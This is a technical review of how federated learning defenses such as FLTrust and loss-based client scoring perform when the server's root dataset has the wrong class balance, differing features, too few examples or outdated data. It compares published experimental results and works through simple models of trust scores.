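$$\frac{4bG}{m}+\frac{2b^2(m-q)G}{m^2(m-b)}$$

where $q$ is the number of faulty clients and $G$ limits the expected squared length of an honest gradient. More training does not shrink these terms. With 20 clients, $b=4$ and no faults, they add up to $0.9G$, although the squared gradient they are supposed to limit cannot exceed $G$ anyway. This is for a server without mismatch, since the theorem assumes that the root loss equals the clients' overall loss on average.

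Discarding honest clients harms the global model less when their data overlap more with other clients' data. Fang and colleagues tested their rules with logistic regression on MNIST, using 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and 100 validation examples drawn uniformly from the test data. Without an attack, adding the removal step left the error rates unchanged at 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median.

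Results under attack were mixed. With the attack designed for the trimmed mean, loss-based removal brought that rule's error from 0.23 back down to 0.12, but removal by error rate raised the median's error from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest clients. They also warn that their defenses slow the model's adaptation to new data, because a client with new data may look malicious. The root data in these tests matched the clients' pooled data, so any effect of mismatch would be additional.

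### What an average hides

The root loss is an average over classes, so a loss score can be split up exactly. If $r_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the root data and $\delta_{ic}$ is the drop in loss on that class after client $i$'s update, then

$$s_i=\sum_c r_c\,\delta_{ic}$$

Accuracy splits up by class in the same way. A class with $r_c=0$ has no effect on the score, however well the model classifies it, and a class with a small share has little effect. In the experiments by Lakas and Ferrag, the final model's accuracy averaged 82% over three runs, but in one of those runs the model recognised only 6% of cross-site scripting attacks and 13% of password attacks.

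The server can learn more from the separate $\delta_{ic}$ than from their average. Suppose one of 100 root examples is a seven. The honest client in the toy model still gets a negative average score, −0.054, but the separate values show a drop of 0.84 on sevens and a rise of 0.063 on the other classes. The server could recognise this pattern as coming from a specialised client. However, $\delta_{ic}$ is very noisy when the root data has only one example of class $c$, and it can't be computed when there are none.

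*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this list of changes the loss impact per class. It uses the list because honest validators with different data agree more closely on it than on average loss. It then ranks models by their lowest entry. This removes the dependence on class proportions, but the honest client with sevens would still have a lowest entry of −0.063. *FLShield* partly avoids this problem by combining several clients' updates before testing them. It also has clients do the testing, because data collected by a server may not represent the clients.

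### Experiments

Controlled tests of root-data mismatch are rarer for loss scores than for FLTrust. The Zeno++ experiments set aside 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images for the server and divided the rest among the clients at random, so the server and clients all had similar data. During attacks, the filter still rejected about half of the correct gradients. Xie and colleagues also tested the original Zeno with different data on each client, but gave the server access to the entire dataset.

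Lakas and Ferrag changed the server's class proportions. Their main validation set has 110,407 examples of network traffic in the same proportions as the training data, where the rarest of the 15 classes makes up 0.1%. They also scored clients on a balanced set of 2,250 examples, with 150 from each class. With the balanced set, accuracy averaged over three runs fell from 81.9% to 81.6%, and the F1 score averaged over classes fell from 0.642 to 0.637. Precision fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, although they write that all metrics moved by less than one percentage point. Precision varied by four to five points between runs, so the drop may be partly chance.

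They attribute the small effect to the score being the difference between two losses on the same data, which they say largely cancels any bias in the validation set. The formula for $s_i$ does not support this. Subtracting the losses removes only the part of the loss that the update leaves unchanged, and the class shares $r_c$ still weight the changes in loss.

Their setup offers other explanations. Both validation sets cover all 15 classes, the average client has about eight of them, and there are no attackers. The scores also have limited effect because they determine only which clients take part. The server picks seven clients per round by reputation and three at random, so a client with a poor reputation still has about a 3% chance of selection in each round, compared with 10% if all ten places were random. Once selected, it gets the normal weight. Lakas and Ferrag caution that the method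 may undervalue classes missing from the validation set, but they did not test this.

*Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) describes an experiment closer to that case. It uses CIFAR-10 images, one attacker that sends noise, and one honest client whose data is missing from the server's validation set. The defense also uses a second signal based on counterfactuals (altered inputs that would change a model's prediction), so the test does not isolate the loss score.

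*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) varies the clients' data while keeping the server's balanced. Its method sorts client models by root loss and adds them to the average one at a time, starting with the best, until the root loss stops falling. The server scores models on half of the standard test set and measures accuracy on the other half. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the rounds after the attack starts. There are ten clients, three of them malicious in the attack rows. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, uses no server data but was given the true number of attackers.

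| Dataset and attack | FedGreed, mild skew | FedGreed, strong skew | Multi-Krum, mild skew | Multi-Krum, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 64.7 | 51.0 | 64.3 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 63.2 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 63.4 | 10.2 | 63.4 | 23.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 88.5 | 82.9 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels | 87.3 | 77.8 | 73.3 | 59.8 |
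| Fashion-MNIST, random noise | 87.7 | 19.4 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

FedGreed handles flipped labels much better than Multi-Krum, even when the clients' data are strongly skewed. Under random noise and strong skew, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of guessing. On the easier MNIST digits, its accuracy was still 95.5% in that setting and dropped to 14.1% only with eight malicious clients.

Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest model trained on very skewed data may make so little progress on the server's data that its loss resembles a malicious model's. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes this worse because it rises sharply with confident mistakes. For example, an honest model might be almost certain and correct on two of ten classes but give the right answer a probability of only 0.001 on the other eight. Its average loss on balanced data would be about 5.5. A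 model that has learned nothing and gives every class a probability of 0.1 would rank higher, with a loss of 2.3. Accuracy would rank the two correctly, with 20% for the honest model and 10% for the other.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accommodates clients with skewed data by having each client train on a small batch of the server's data as well as its own. The server then checks how confidently each returned model classifies that batch. An honest client with unusual data can pass this check because its model was trained on the same batch.

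## Measured effects of a root set with the wrong class balance

Cao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a trained network loses when the server's root dataset has the wrong class balance, using all six of their datasets. They built root datasets of 100 examples and varied the fraction that came from class 1, which they call the bias probability. They drew the remaining examples at random from the other classes.

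On a task with ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a balanced root dataset. At 0.4, the root dataset has 40 examples of class 1 and about seven of each other class, and at 1.0 it has only class 1. The balanced value is 0.125 for CH-MNIST, which has eight classes of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, and 0.17 for HAR, the phone-sensor dataset with six activities.

A fifth of the clients were malicious in every attack test. Four of the attacks were untargeted. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients reverse the order of the labels, so that zeros become nines and ones become eights. The Krum and Trim attacks come from Fang and colleagues, who designed them to defeat Krum and the coordinate-wise rules. The fourth is the adaptive attack on FLTrust.

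Each FLTrust cell gives the error rate without an attack, followed by the highest error rate under any of the four untargeted attacks. The last column is a benchmark from the same study. It takes the highest error of each of four other methods (plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median) under the same attacks and shows the lowest of the four. MNIST-0.1 and MNIST-0.5 contain the same digits, but the clients' data are IID in the first and skewed ($q = 0.5$) in the second.

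| Dataset | Balanced | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Best rule without root data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.27 |
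| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.72 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.13 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.47 |

### Small losses, then collapse

At bias probabilities up to 0.4, FLTrust's error under any given attack exceeded its error with a balanced root dataset by at most 0.04 on five datasets and at most 0.07 on CIFAR-10. FLTrust therefore tolerated a fairly large imbalance on the ten-class tasks, where a bias probability of 0.4 gives one class four times its proper share of the root dataset.

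The error often jumps when the bias probability exceeds 0.4. Under the adaptive attack on MNIST-0.5, it was 0.13 at a bias probability of 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8. Across the 24 combinations of six datasets and four untargeted attacks, the error reached 0.30 or more in none at 0.4, 7 at 0.6, 15 at 0.8 and all 24 at 1.0.

An error of 0.90 on ten equally common classes is no better than guessing. On MNIST, many of the collapsed models had an error of 0.89, which is what a model would get by predicting "one" for every image, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Predicting any other single digit for every image gives an error of at least 0.90 after rounding. These models may have learned to predict only the most common class in the root dataset, although the error rate alone cannot prove it.

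The last column shows that at 0.4, FLTrust's worst error is lower than that of every rule without root data on all six datasets. At 0.8 the order is reversed on all six, so a provider with such a root dataset would have been safer without it. The crossover lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on MNIST-0.1, Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST, and between 0.6 and 0.8 on the others. This comparison slightly favours Krum and the trimmed mean, because Cao and colleagues gave both rules the exact number of malicious clients.

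A fifth of the clients were malicious, far fewer than FLTrust can withstand with representative root data. With such data, its error under adaptive attacks stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack even when about 40% of the clients were malicious, and on some datasets 60%.

### Accuracy without an attack gives little warning

On MNIST-0.1 at a bias probability of 0.6, the error was 0.05 without an attack and 0.89 under the Krum attack. The other datasets show the same pattern. At the first bias level where some attack pushed the error above 0.30, the error without an attack was only 0.01 to 0.06 higher than with a balanced root dataset. An unbalanced root dataset takes weight away from honest clients, which matters much less when there are no malicious clients to gain that weight.

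A provider would have trouble noticing this small rise, because measuring it requires test data with the right class proportions. A provider who had such data could have used some of it as root data. Test examples from the same source as the root dataset would share its imbalance.

The adaptive attack, which was designed against FLTrust, was not always the most harmful. In the same MNIST-0.1 setting, it raised the error to only 0.12, while the Krum attack raised it to 0.89. The adaptive attack starts from the Trim attack's updates and adjusts them by random search, with ten passes of ten steps for each malicious client. Its error on MNIST-0.1 equals the Trim attack's at every bias level up to 0.6, so the search may have stayed close to its starting point. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, so the errors in the table are a lower limit on what an attacker could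 achieve. A better attack might cause a collapse at a smaller bias.

The experiments also included the Scaling attack, a targeted attack in which malicious clients add examples with a hidden trigger to their training data, label them with a class of the attacker's choice and then greatly enlarge their updates. The share of triggered test examples that received the attacker's label was at most 0.06 at every bias level, except on HAR at a bias of 1.0, where it was 0.34. A low share doesn't show that the collapsed models are robust, because the attacker's label on MNIST was zero and a model that predicts "one" for every image never outputs that label.

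### Why the datasets differ

MNIST-0.1 and MNIST-0.5 can be compared directly because they differ only in how the data are split among clients. Without an attack, an unbalanced root dataset did more harm when the clients' data were skewed. At a bias probability of 0.8, the error was 0.05 with IID clients and 0.11 with skewed clients. At 1.0, the errors were 0.34 and 0.80. This fits the earlier point that unequal weights matter little among IID clients.

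Under attack, the result was the opposite. At 0.6, the Krum attack caused an error of 0.89 with IID clients and 0.12 with skewed ones. At 0.8, the errors with IID and skewed clients were 0.78 and 0.25 under label flipping, and 0.46 and 0.16 under the Trim attack. The toy model does not predict this. With 80% of the root dataset in one class, no feature overlap and malicious trust scores fixed at 0.5, the attackers would get 24% of the weight among IID clients and 35% among skewed ones. However, real attackers' trust scores are not fixed and may depend on the client split. The study does not explain the result. Chance may also have contributed, since each setting has only one reported value.

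CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which FLTrust collapsed without an attack at a bias level of 0.8. The ResNet20 architecture cannot fully explain this, because FLTrust had an error of only 0.13 on CH-MNIST with the same architecture and bias level. CH-MNIST has fewer classes, so at 0.8 each class other than the overrepresented one keeps nearly three root examples on average, compared with about two on CIFAR-10.

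With so few examples, the root dataset can miss some classes by chance. On a ten-class task, a bias probability of 0.6 leaves 40 examples for the other nine classes. If the server draws them independently, the chance that at least one class gets none is about 8%. At 0.8, only 20 examples are left, and the chance rises to about 64%. At the same bias probability, it is about 30% for CH-MNIST, which has eight classes, and 6% for HAR, which has six. HAR also held up best at 0.8, with errors of at most 0.14 under every untargeted attack except the adaptive one.

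Missing classes may therefore contribute to the sudden failures at 0.8, but they are unlikely to have caused the failures at 0.6. On MNIST-0.1 and Fashion-MNIST, the root dataset probably still contained every class when the Krum attack succeeded.

At 1.0, the error on HAR was the same 0.48 without an attack and under all five attacks. A model that always predicted the same activity would have an error above 0.80, so this one had learned something. However, the malicious clients apparently no longer affected the result. The simplest explanation would be that the updates had become too small to matter or that no update had a positive trust score.

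### A task with 100 classes

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) varied the root dataset's bias probability on Purchase-100, a task with many more classes. The dataset describes customers by 600 yes-or-no features and sorts them into 100 classes. The clients' data were IID, the root dataset again had 100 examples, and 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. Attack impact is the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy with it, both averaged over the last tenth of the training rounds. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

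| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack impact (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91 | 8.83 | 65.08 |
| 0.3 | 71.52 | 9.95 | 61.57 |
| 0.5 | 68.50 | 10.25 | 58.25 |
| 0.7 | 61.90 | 14.82 | 47.08 |
| 0.9 | 60.22 | 17.11 | 43.11 |

Here accuracy declines gradually, though it falls fastest between 0.5 and 0.7. Even at 0.9 and under attack, the model gets 43% of the test examples right, compared with about 1% for guessing. Without an attack, accuracy falls earlier than on the digits. It is 12 points lower at 0.7 than at 0.1, whereas FLTrust lost only 6 points on MNIST-0.5 between 0.1 and 0.8.

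It is unclear what a bias probability of 0.1 means on this task. With 100 classes, a balanced root dataset has a bias probability of 0.01. By the original definition, a root dataset with a bias probability of 0.1 would hold ten examples of the chosen class, ten times its balanced share. Mouri and colleagues write that the setting makes every class contribute equally and keeps each class to at most 10% of the root dataset. Both statements would be true of a ten-class task. The first row may therefore describe a root dataset that is balanced or one that is already biased. If it was biased, the bias did little harm, judging by the 74.82% that plain averaging reached without an attack.

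The number of classes may also explain the gradual decline. Even a uniform random root dataset of 100 examples would miss about 37 of the 100 classes on average. By the original definition, a bias probability of 0.1 leaves 90 examples for the other 99 classes, and about 40 of those classes would be missing. About 60 would be missing at 0.5, and about 89 at 0.9. The root dataset therefore loses classes steadily as the bias increases, whereas on a ten-class task it usually keeps all of them until the bias is high. Mouri and colleagues did not propose or test this explanation.

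The choice of attack may matter just as much. Mouri and colleagues ran this test with one attack, which uses no knowledge of the server's defense. In the FLTrust study, some attacks made the model fail at bias levels where others had almost no effect. On Fashion-MNIST at a bias of 0.8, for instance, the error was 0.14 under label flipping and 0.90 under the Krum attack. A test with several attacks might have found a sudden jump in error on Purchase as well. Mouri and colleagues also tested no bias level above 0.9, and on five of the six datasets in the FLTrust study, the model failed without an attack only at 1.0.

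Mouri and colleagues still recommend FLTrust for servers that can collect a small trusted dataset, because it was the most consistent defense in their tests. They add that it is highly sensitive to that dataset's class distribution.

### Root data from half the classes

A root dataset can also favour several classes. *martFL* (2023) describes a marketplace in which a buyer pays data providers for model updates and uses a root dataset to decide which updates to buy. One of its experiments tests FLTrust with root data that come mainly from half of the classes. The root dataset has 200 examples, or 120 for TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. None of the providers are attackers, but 20%, 30% or 40% of them have skewed data and the rest have balanced data. The table gives FLTrust's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

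| Dataset | Balanced root data, no skewed providers | Biased root data, 20% skewed | Biased root data, 30% skewed | Biased root data, 40% skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 87.4 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| AG News | 80.9 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 43.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 |

The number of skewed providers made little difference once the root data were biased. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly as their number increased. The description of the experiment does not specify whether the skewed providers favoured the same classes as the root dataset, which would affect how much weight they receive.

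The first column differs from the others in its providers as well as its root data. Its providers all have balanced classes but hold very different amounts of data, so some of the gap could come from them. Results for CFFL, a second rule in the same experiment, suggest that this effect is small on CIFAR-10. CFFL evaluates each provider's model for accuracy on the root data, and CFFL's own accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 63.3% when the root data became biased and 20% of the providers became skewed. The providers' data were evidently still good enough to train a model.

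CFFL did no better than FLTrust on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. CFFL's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 44.1%. A model that recognises only the two classes favoured by the root data could reach at most 50% on a balanced test, so both rules may have produced such a model. The effect of class mismatch has rarely been measured for a score based on accuracy, and this result shows that the damage can be as great as for a score based on direction.

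FLTrust lost accuracy because it bought fewer updates, even though all of the providers were honest. On CIFAR-10, it bought 39% of the updates per round with balanced root data, but only 8% with biased root data and 20% skewed providers. On AG News, the share fell from 66% to 12%.

*martFL* attributes the mild effect on Fashion-MNIST to an easy task and a small network with about 44,000 parameters, compared with about 1 million for CIFAR-10 and 3 million for the two text tasks. The FLTrust study found a similar difference between the tasks, with Fashion-MNIST losing little accuracy without an attack until the bias became extreme, and CIFAR-10 failing first.

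The complete failure on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the stopping rule. All five runs with 20% skewed providers ended at exactly 10.00% accuracy, the score of a model that gives every image the same label. Training stopped when the best validation accuracy had not improved for 100 rounds. If biased root data only delayed the start of learning, this rule could have ended training before the model improved. In contrast, Cao and colleagues trained for a fixed 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

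Even so, the result shows why the bias probability is an incomplete measure of class mismatch. In the toy model, the trust score of a client with balanced data depends on the root dataset only through the sum of its squared class shares. This sum is 0.2 both for a ten-class root dataset with a bias probability of 0.4 and for one split evenly between five of the ten classes. If classes share no features, both root datasets give a trust score of 0.71 at the first training step. Yet FLTrust had its usual error of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 with the first root dataset, and failed in *martFL*'s approximation of the second. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings were different. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that training can partly correct for a lopsided root dataset only if every class is present, and the first root dataset still has about seven examples of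 each of the nine less common classes.

### Limits of the bias-probability design

Cao and colleagues always over-represented class 1, which is presumably the digit one in MNIST and trousers in Fashion-MNIST. Both are easy for a network to recognise. A model that quickly fits most of the root dataset produces short root updates, so an easy class could be a particularly bad one to over-represent. Over-representing a class that is often confused with others, such as shirts, might have different effects, but the study did not test this.

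The experiment also does not test a root dataset that is balanced except for one missing class. At settings up to 0.8, the server draws from every class, and at 1.0 it draws from only one. A single missing class could lead the defense to exclude honest clients who specialise in that class.

Raising the bias probability also makes examples of the other classes scarce. The root dataset always has 100 examples, so at a bias probability of 0.8 the other nine classes have about two examples each. In a root dataset of 1,000 examples with the same proportions, they would have about 22 each. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500, but only with representative samples, so their results do not show whether a larger root dataset could compensate for bias.

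As in the main experiments, the root examples came from the clients' own pool. This rules out feature mismatch, because an image of the digit 1 in the root dataset looks like the clients' images of it. Removing the root examples from the pool has a small side effect on CH-MNIST, where the clients share about 500 training images of each class. At a bias probability of 1.0, the server takes 100 images of class 1, which leaves the clients with about a fifth fewer images of that class.

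The table in the FLTrust study gives one value per setting and no measure of spread. On Fashion-MNIST at a bias level of 0.6, the error was 0.15 without an attack and 0.12 under label flipping. Flipped labels should not improve a model, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be due to chance. The jumps to 0.90 are far too large to be due to chance, but the bias level at which they occur could depend on which 100 examples the server drew.

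## Root data that differ in features or are too few

The bias-probability experiments did not include feature mismatch, but a real root dataset may come from a different camera or hospital than the clients' data, or contain other people's handwriting. Honest clients can then get low scores even if the class proportions match perfectly.

### Same labels, different inputs

A gradient depends on the inputs as well as the labels. If two cameras produce different features for a zebra, training on their pictures changes different weights, even though both sets are labeled "zebra". Bao and He's mixing rule assumes that inputs of a given class follow the same distribution everywhere, so in this case it no longer relates the client to the root dataset.

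Suppose the client and the root dataset both have all classes in equal proportions. Within each source, average feature vectors have length 1, and those of different classes have an inner product of $s$, as before. Between the two sources, the inner product is $t$ for the same class and $u$ for different classes. At the first step,

$$\cos(g_i, g_0) = \frac{t-u}{1-s}$$

If the sources match, $t = 1$ and $u = s$, so the cosine is 1. With $s = 0.5$, $t = 0.3$ and $u = 0.2$, the trust score is only 0.2. If the client's zebras resemble the root dataset's wildebeest as much as they resemble its zebras, the score is zero. A general resemblance between the sources, such as the same grass in the background, doesn't raise the score, because it increases $t$ and $u$ equally.

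The consequences depend on how many clients have the unfamiliar camera. Suppose there are 80 honest clients and 20 attackers, and each attacker has a trust score of 0.5. The attackers get 11% of the weight if all the honest clients match the root dataset and score 1, but 38% if all the honest clients score 0.2 because they have the unfamiliar camera. Without attackers, giving every client a score of 0.2 would leave their weights equal. But if only half of the honest clients have the unfamiliar camera, that half gets 17% of the weight even without attackers, and the model learns mainly from pictures like those in the root dataset.

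Loss scores have the same problem because, for small updates, they depend on the same cosine. However, the cosine formula applies only to the toy model's first step. A deep network learns features during training, which may increase or reduce the similarity between the two sources.

Feature differences among clients need not cause trouble if the root dataset covers them. For the phone-sensor dataset HAR, Cao and colleagues drew the 100 root examples from all 30 people who served as clients. That is an average of about three examples per person, and only about one person would be expected to have none. FLTrust's error was at most 0.05 under attack, compared with 0.03 for plain averaging without an attack. Cao and colleagues did not test the case where a provider records its own employees and so has no examples from any client.

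### Root data from another source

There is little controlled evidence on feature mismatch. A clean test would train the same clients twice, once with root data from their own source and once with root data from another hospital, camera or region, keeping the number of root examples and the class proportions the same. The experiments below all use root data that differ from the clients' data in some way, but none makes this comparison.

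*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) tests FLTrust with root data from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Under attacks meant to lower general accuracy, FLTrust's accuracy was mostly 11.35% or 13.15%. Exactly 11.35% of MNIST's test images are ones, so a model with that accuracy probably labelled every digit as a one. Sageflow, another defense that used the same server data, kept 75% to 99% accuracy.

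The difference in features may not be the only cause of this failure, because SVHN's classes are also imbalanced. The digit 1 is the most common and makes up about 19% of the training images. Even with SVHN root data, FLTrust did much better in the benchmark's tests with hidden triggers. Its accuracy there ranged from 60% to 98%, and the attacks succeeded on at most 21% of the triggered examples. Sageflow's accuracy stayed above 96% in those tests, but some attacks against it succeeded almost every time.

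Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, deliberately gave the server imperfect data. When the clients had CIFAR-10 images, the server had 900 photographs from STL-10, a similar dataset, with 100 from each of nine classes and none of frogs. When the clients had handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST, the server had 900 characters in a cursive computer font, 20 for each of the 45 classes. Training on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

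They tried two filters. The angle filter discards updates that point more than 90 degrees away from the direction that lowers the server's loss. FLTrust uses the same cutoff but also weights the updates. The loss filter discards the half of updates with the lowest loss scores. The server then combines the remaining updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. The table gives accuracy in percent for clients with strongly skewed classes.

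| Clients' data | Malicious clients | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 71.4 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 61.4 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| EMNIST | None | 85.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| EMNIST | 30% | 81.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

With 30% malicious clients, the server would have had better results without using its own data. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median can withstand attacks by up to half of the clients, so filtering mostly just removes honest updates. When 60% of the clients were malicious, accuracy was below 15% with or without a filter.

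It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss comes from feature mismatch. The loss filter always discards half of the updates, which would remove honest clients even with perfect server data. The clients' skew also matters. Without an attack, the angle filter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points with strong skew but by 4.5 points with milder skew, although the server data were the same. The lack of frog images in the server data may also have contributed on CIFAR-10. The EMNIST server data had examples of every class, but many classes combine capital and small letters, and the server had only one of the two.

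Mai and colleagues also let the server train the global model on its own data in every round. With the angle filter in use, a small amount of this training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 69.3% without an attack and 62.4% with 30% malicious clients. Larger amounts sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. On EMNIST with milder skew and no attackers, it fell to 61.1% in one setting, compared with 85.5% for the same training without the filter. They explain that the model had converged to fit the server's data, and the filter then rejected the clients' updates, so learning stopped.

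This is more direct evidence of the kind of stall that FLTrust's formula suggests. It arose under favourable conditions, though, because FLTrust does not add the server's own update to the model.

### Wildlife cameras in three regions

In a June 2026 experiment, Rassou compared FLTrust with other methods on Snapshot Safari, a collection of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. The 30 clients, six of them malicious, were split evenly among the Karoo semi-desert and Kruger savanna in South Africa and the Serengeti grassland in Tanzania. The model was trained for 200 rounds to sort pictures into 151 categories, but the root dataset had only 100 examples.

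FLTrust's accuracy was 0.6383 without an attack and 0.4297 under the Trim attack. FoggyTrust, which gives each region its own root dataset, had accuracies of 0.6455 and 0.6029. Plain averaging had the highest accuracy in all three settings: no attack, label flipping and the Trim attack.

These results are consistent with harm from feature mismatch, since landscape, light and camera position all affect how an animal looks in a picture. But some species are more common in some regions than in others, so class proportions also differ. Separating the two effects would require root datasets from different regions with the same species proportions.

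The root dataset for FLTrust apparently came from all three regions combined. If so, about a third of it resembled each client's pictures, and the experiment did not test a root dataset from the wrong region. The root dataset was also very small for the task, since 100 images can cover at most 100 of the 151 categories unless several species appear in one picture.

In Rassou's CIFAR-10 results, FLTrust's accuracy also fell by 21 points under the Trim attack, from 0.5334 to 0.3257. The clients' CIFAR-10 data differed only in class proportions, so a drop of this size can occur without any feature mismatch.

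FoggyTrust's smaller drop on Snapshot Safari suggests that regional root data helped against the attack. But it had three root datasets of 100 examples each instead of one, so it also had more root data in total.

Rassou found the success of plain averaging surprising, because it has no protection against attacks. One suggested explanation is that pictures vary so much within each region, for example between day and night, that even regional trust scores become unreliable. The short training may also have contributed. The other experiments in the study ran for 1,500 to 2,500 rounds, so damage from an attack had much more time to accumulate. In the MNIST experiment, the Trim attack lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 0.955 to 0.749.

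### Root data that go out of date

A root dataset can match the clients' data at first and stop matching it later. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals whose patients change because of migration, disease outbreaks or new health programmes. New hospitals may also join from places with different patients.

They simulated this with 100 clients that started with MNIST digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 clients switched to SVHN house numbers or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. The server's validation data remained MNIST. Two of the defenses they tested accept an update only if it is short enough, or close enough to a reference update from the server's data. Both rejected every update from the SVHN clients because those updates were far longer than the limits derived from the MNIST data.

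FLTrust could stall training, although it would not reject an update for its length. Once the model fits the old root data, FLTrust takes only short steps, even though this is when clients with new data could improve the model most. Those clients' updates may also point in directions that the old root data do not support. These predictions follow from FLTrust's formula, but the SLVR experiments did not test them.

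Old server data were only part of the problem in the simulation. A third defense, which used no server data and set its length limit from the median of the clients' updates, also tended to reject the SVHN clients. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the SVHN updates being longer than the median. Any rule that treats the majority as normal can make this mistake when a minority of clients changes first. The simulated switch from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers is much more abrupt than most changes in a hospital's patients would be.

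### How many root examples are enough

Cao and colleagues tested representative root datasets of 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5, the version with skewed client data. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error under attack was close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger root datasets lowered it only slightly. A root dataset of this size is cheap to collect. *RFLPA* (2024), which describes a related defense, says most organisations can afford even 200 examples.

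MNIST has only ten classes. If they are equally common, the chance that 100 random examples miss at least one class is about 0.03%. With 50 examples, the chance is still only about 5%.

With 100 equally common classes, a random example has a 99% chance of not belonging to a given class. The chance that 100 random examples all miss that class is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, which gives the average of 37 missing classes stated for Purchase-100. The table shows how this changes with the size of the root dataset.

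| Random root examples | Average number of missing classes, out of 10 | Average number of missing classes, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 36.6 |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 13.4 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.7 |

A server needs about 50 examples to have a 95% chance of including all classes when there are ten, and about 760 when there are 100. It needs more if some classes are rare. A random root dataset of 100 examples has only about a 10% chance of containing a class that makes up one in 1,000 examples.

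A server can reduce the problem by collecting examples class by class, but for an image dataset with 100 classes, such as CIFAR-100, 100 examples would provide only one per class, which shows little of how images within a class vary. Matching the ten examples per class in the MNIST test would take 1,000 examples. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests root datasets of 2,000 to 6,000 examples on CIFAR-100, or 20 to 60 per class.

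FLTrust uses only part of the root dataset in each round. In the MNIST experiments, the server computed the root update from a random batch of 32 examples. If the root dataset has ten examples of each digit, such a batch lacks at least one digit in about one round in six. These gaps largely even out because different digits are missing in different rounds, but a class absent from the root dataset is missing in every round.

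Very small root datasets can reduce accuracy even with ten classes. When Rassou divided FoggyTrust's root data so that each group of clients had ten examples instead of 100, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 0.9627 to 0.7882.

### Noise in loss and accuracy scores

Small root datasets cause a further problem for defenses that measure accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its accuracy on $n$ random examples has a standard deviation of

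$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3 percentage points, so a measurement anywhere from 84% to 96% would be unsurprising.

A single client's update often changes accuracy by much less than that. The comparison is somewhat more precise than the formula suggests, because the server tests the model on the same examples with and without the update. Only examples that exactly one version gets right affect the measured difference. If these are a fraction $d$ of the examples, the standard deviation of that difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ when the true difference is small.

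Suppose an update corrects the model's answer on 2.5% of all examples and makes a correct answer wrong on 1.5%, for a true gain of one percentage point. On 100 root examples, the measured gain has a standard deviation of two points, so the update appears useless or harmful about 40% of the time. The server would need about 1,600 root examples to reduce the standard deviation to half a point.

Accuracy on 100 examples can also change only in steps of one percentage point. Under the removal rules from Fang and colleagues, leaving out one of 100 updates may not change any of the 100 predictions, and many clients would then tie on error rate. This may partly explain why removal by error rate sometimes did worse than removal by loss in their tests.

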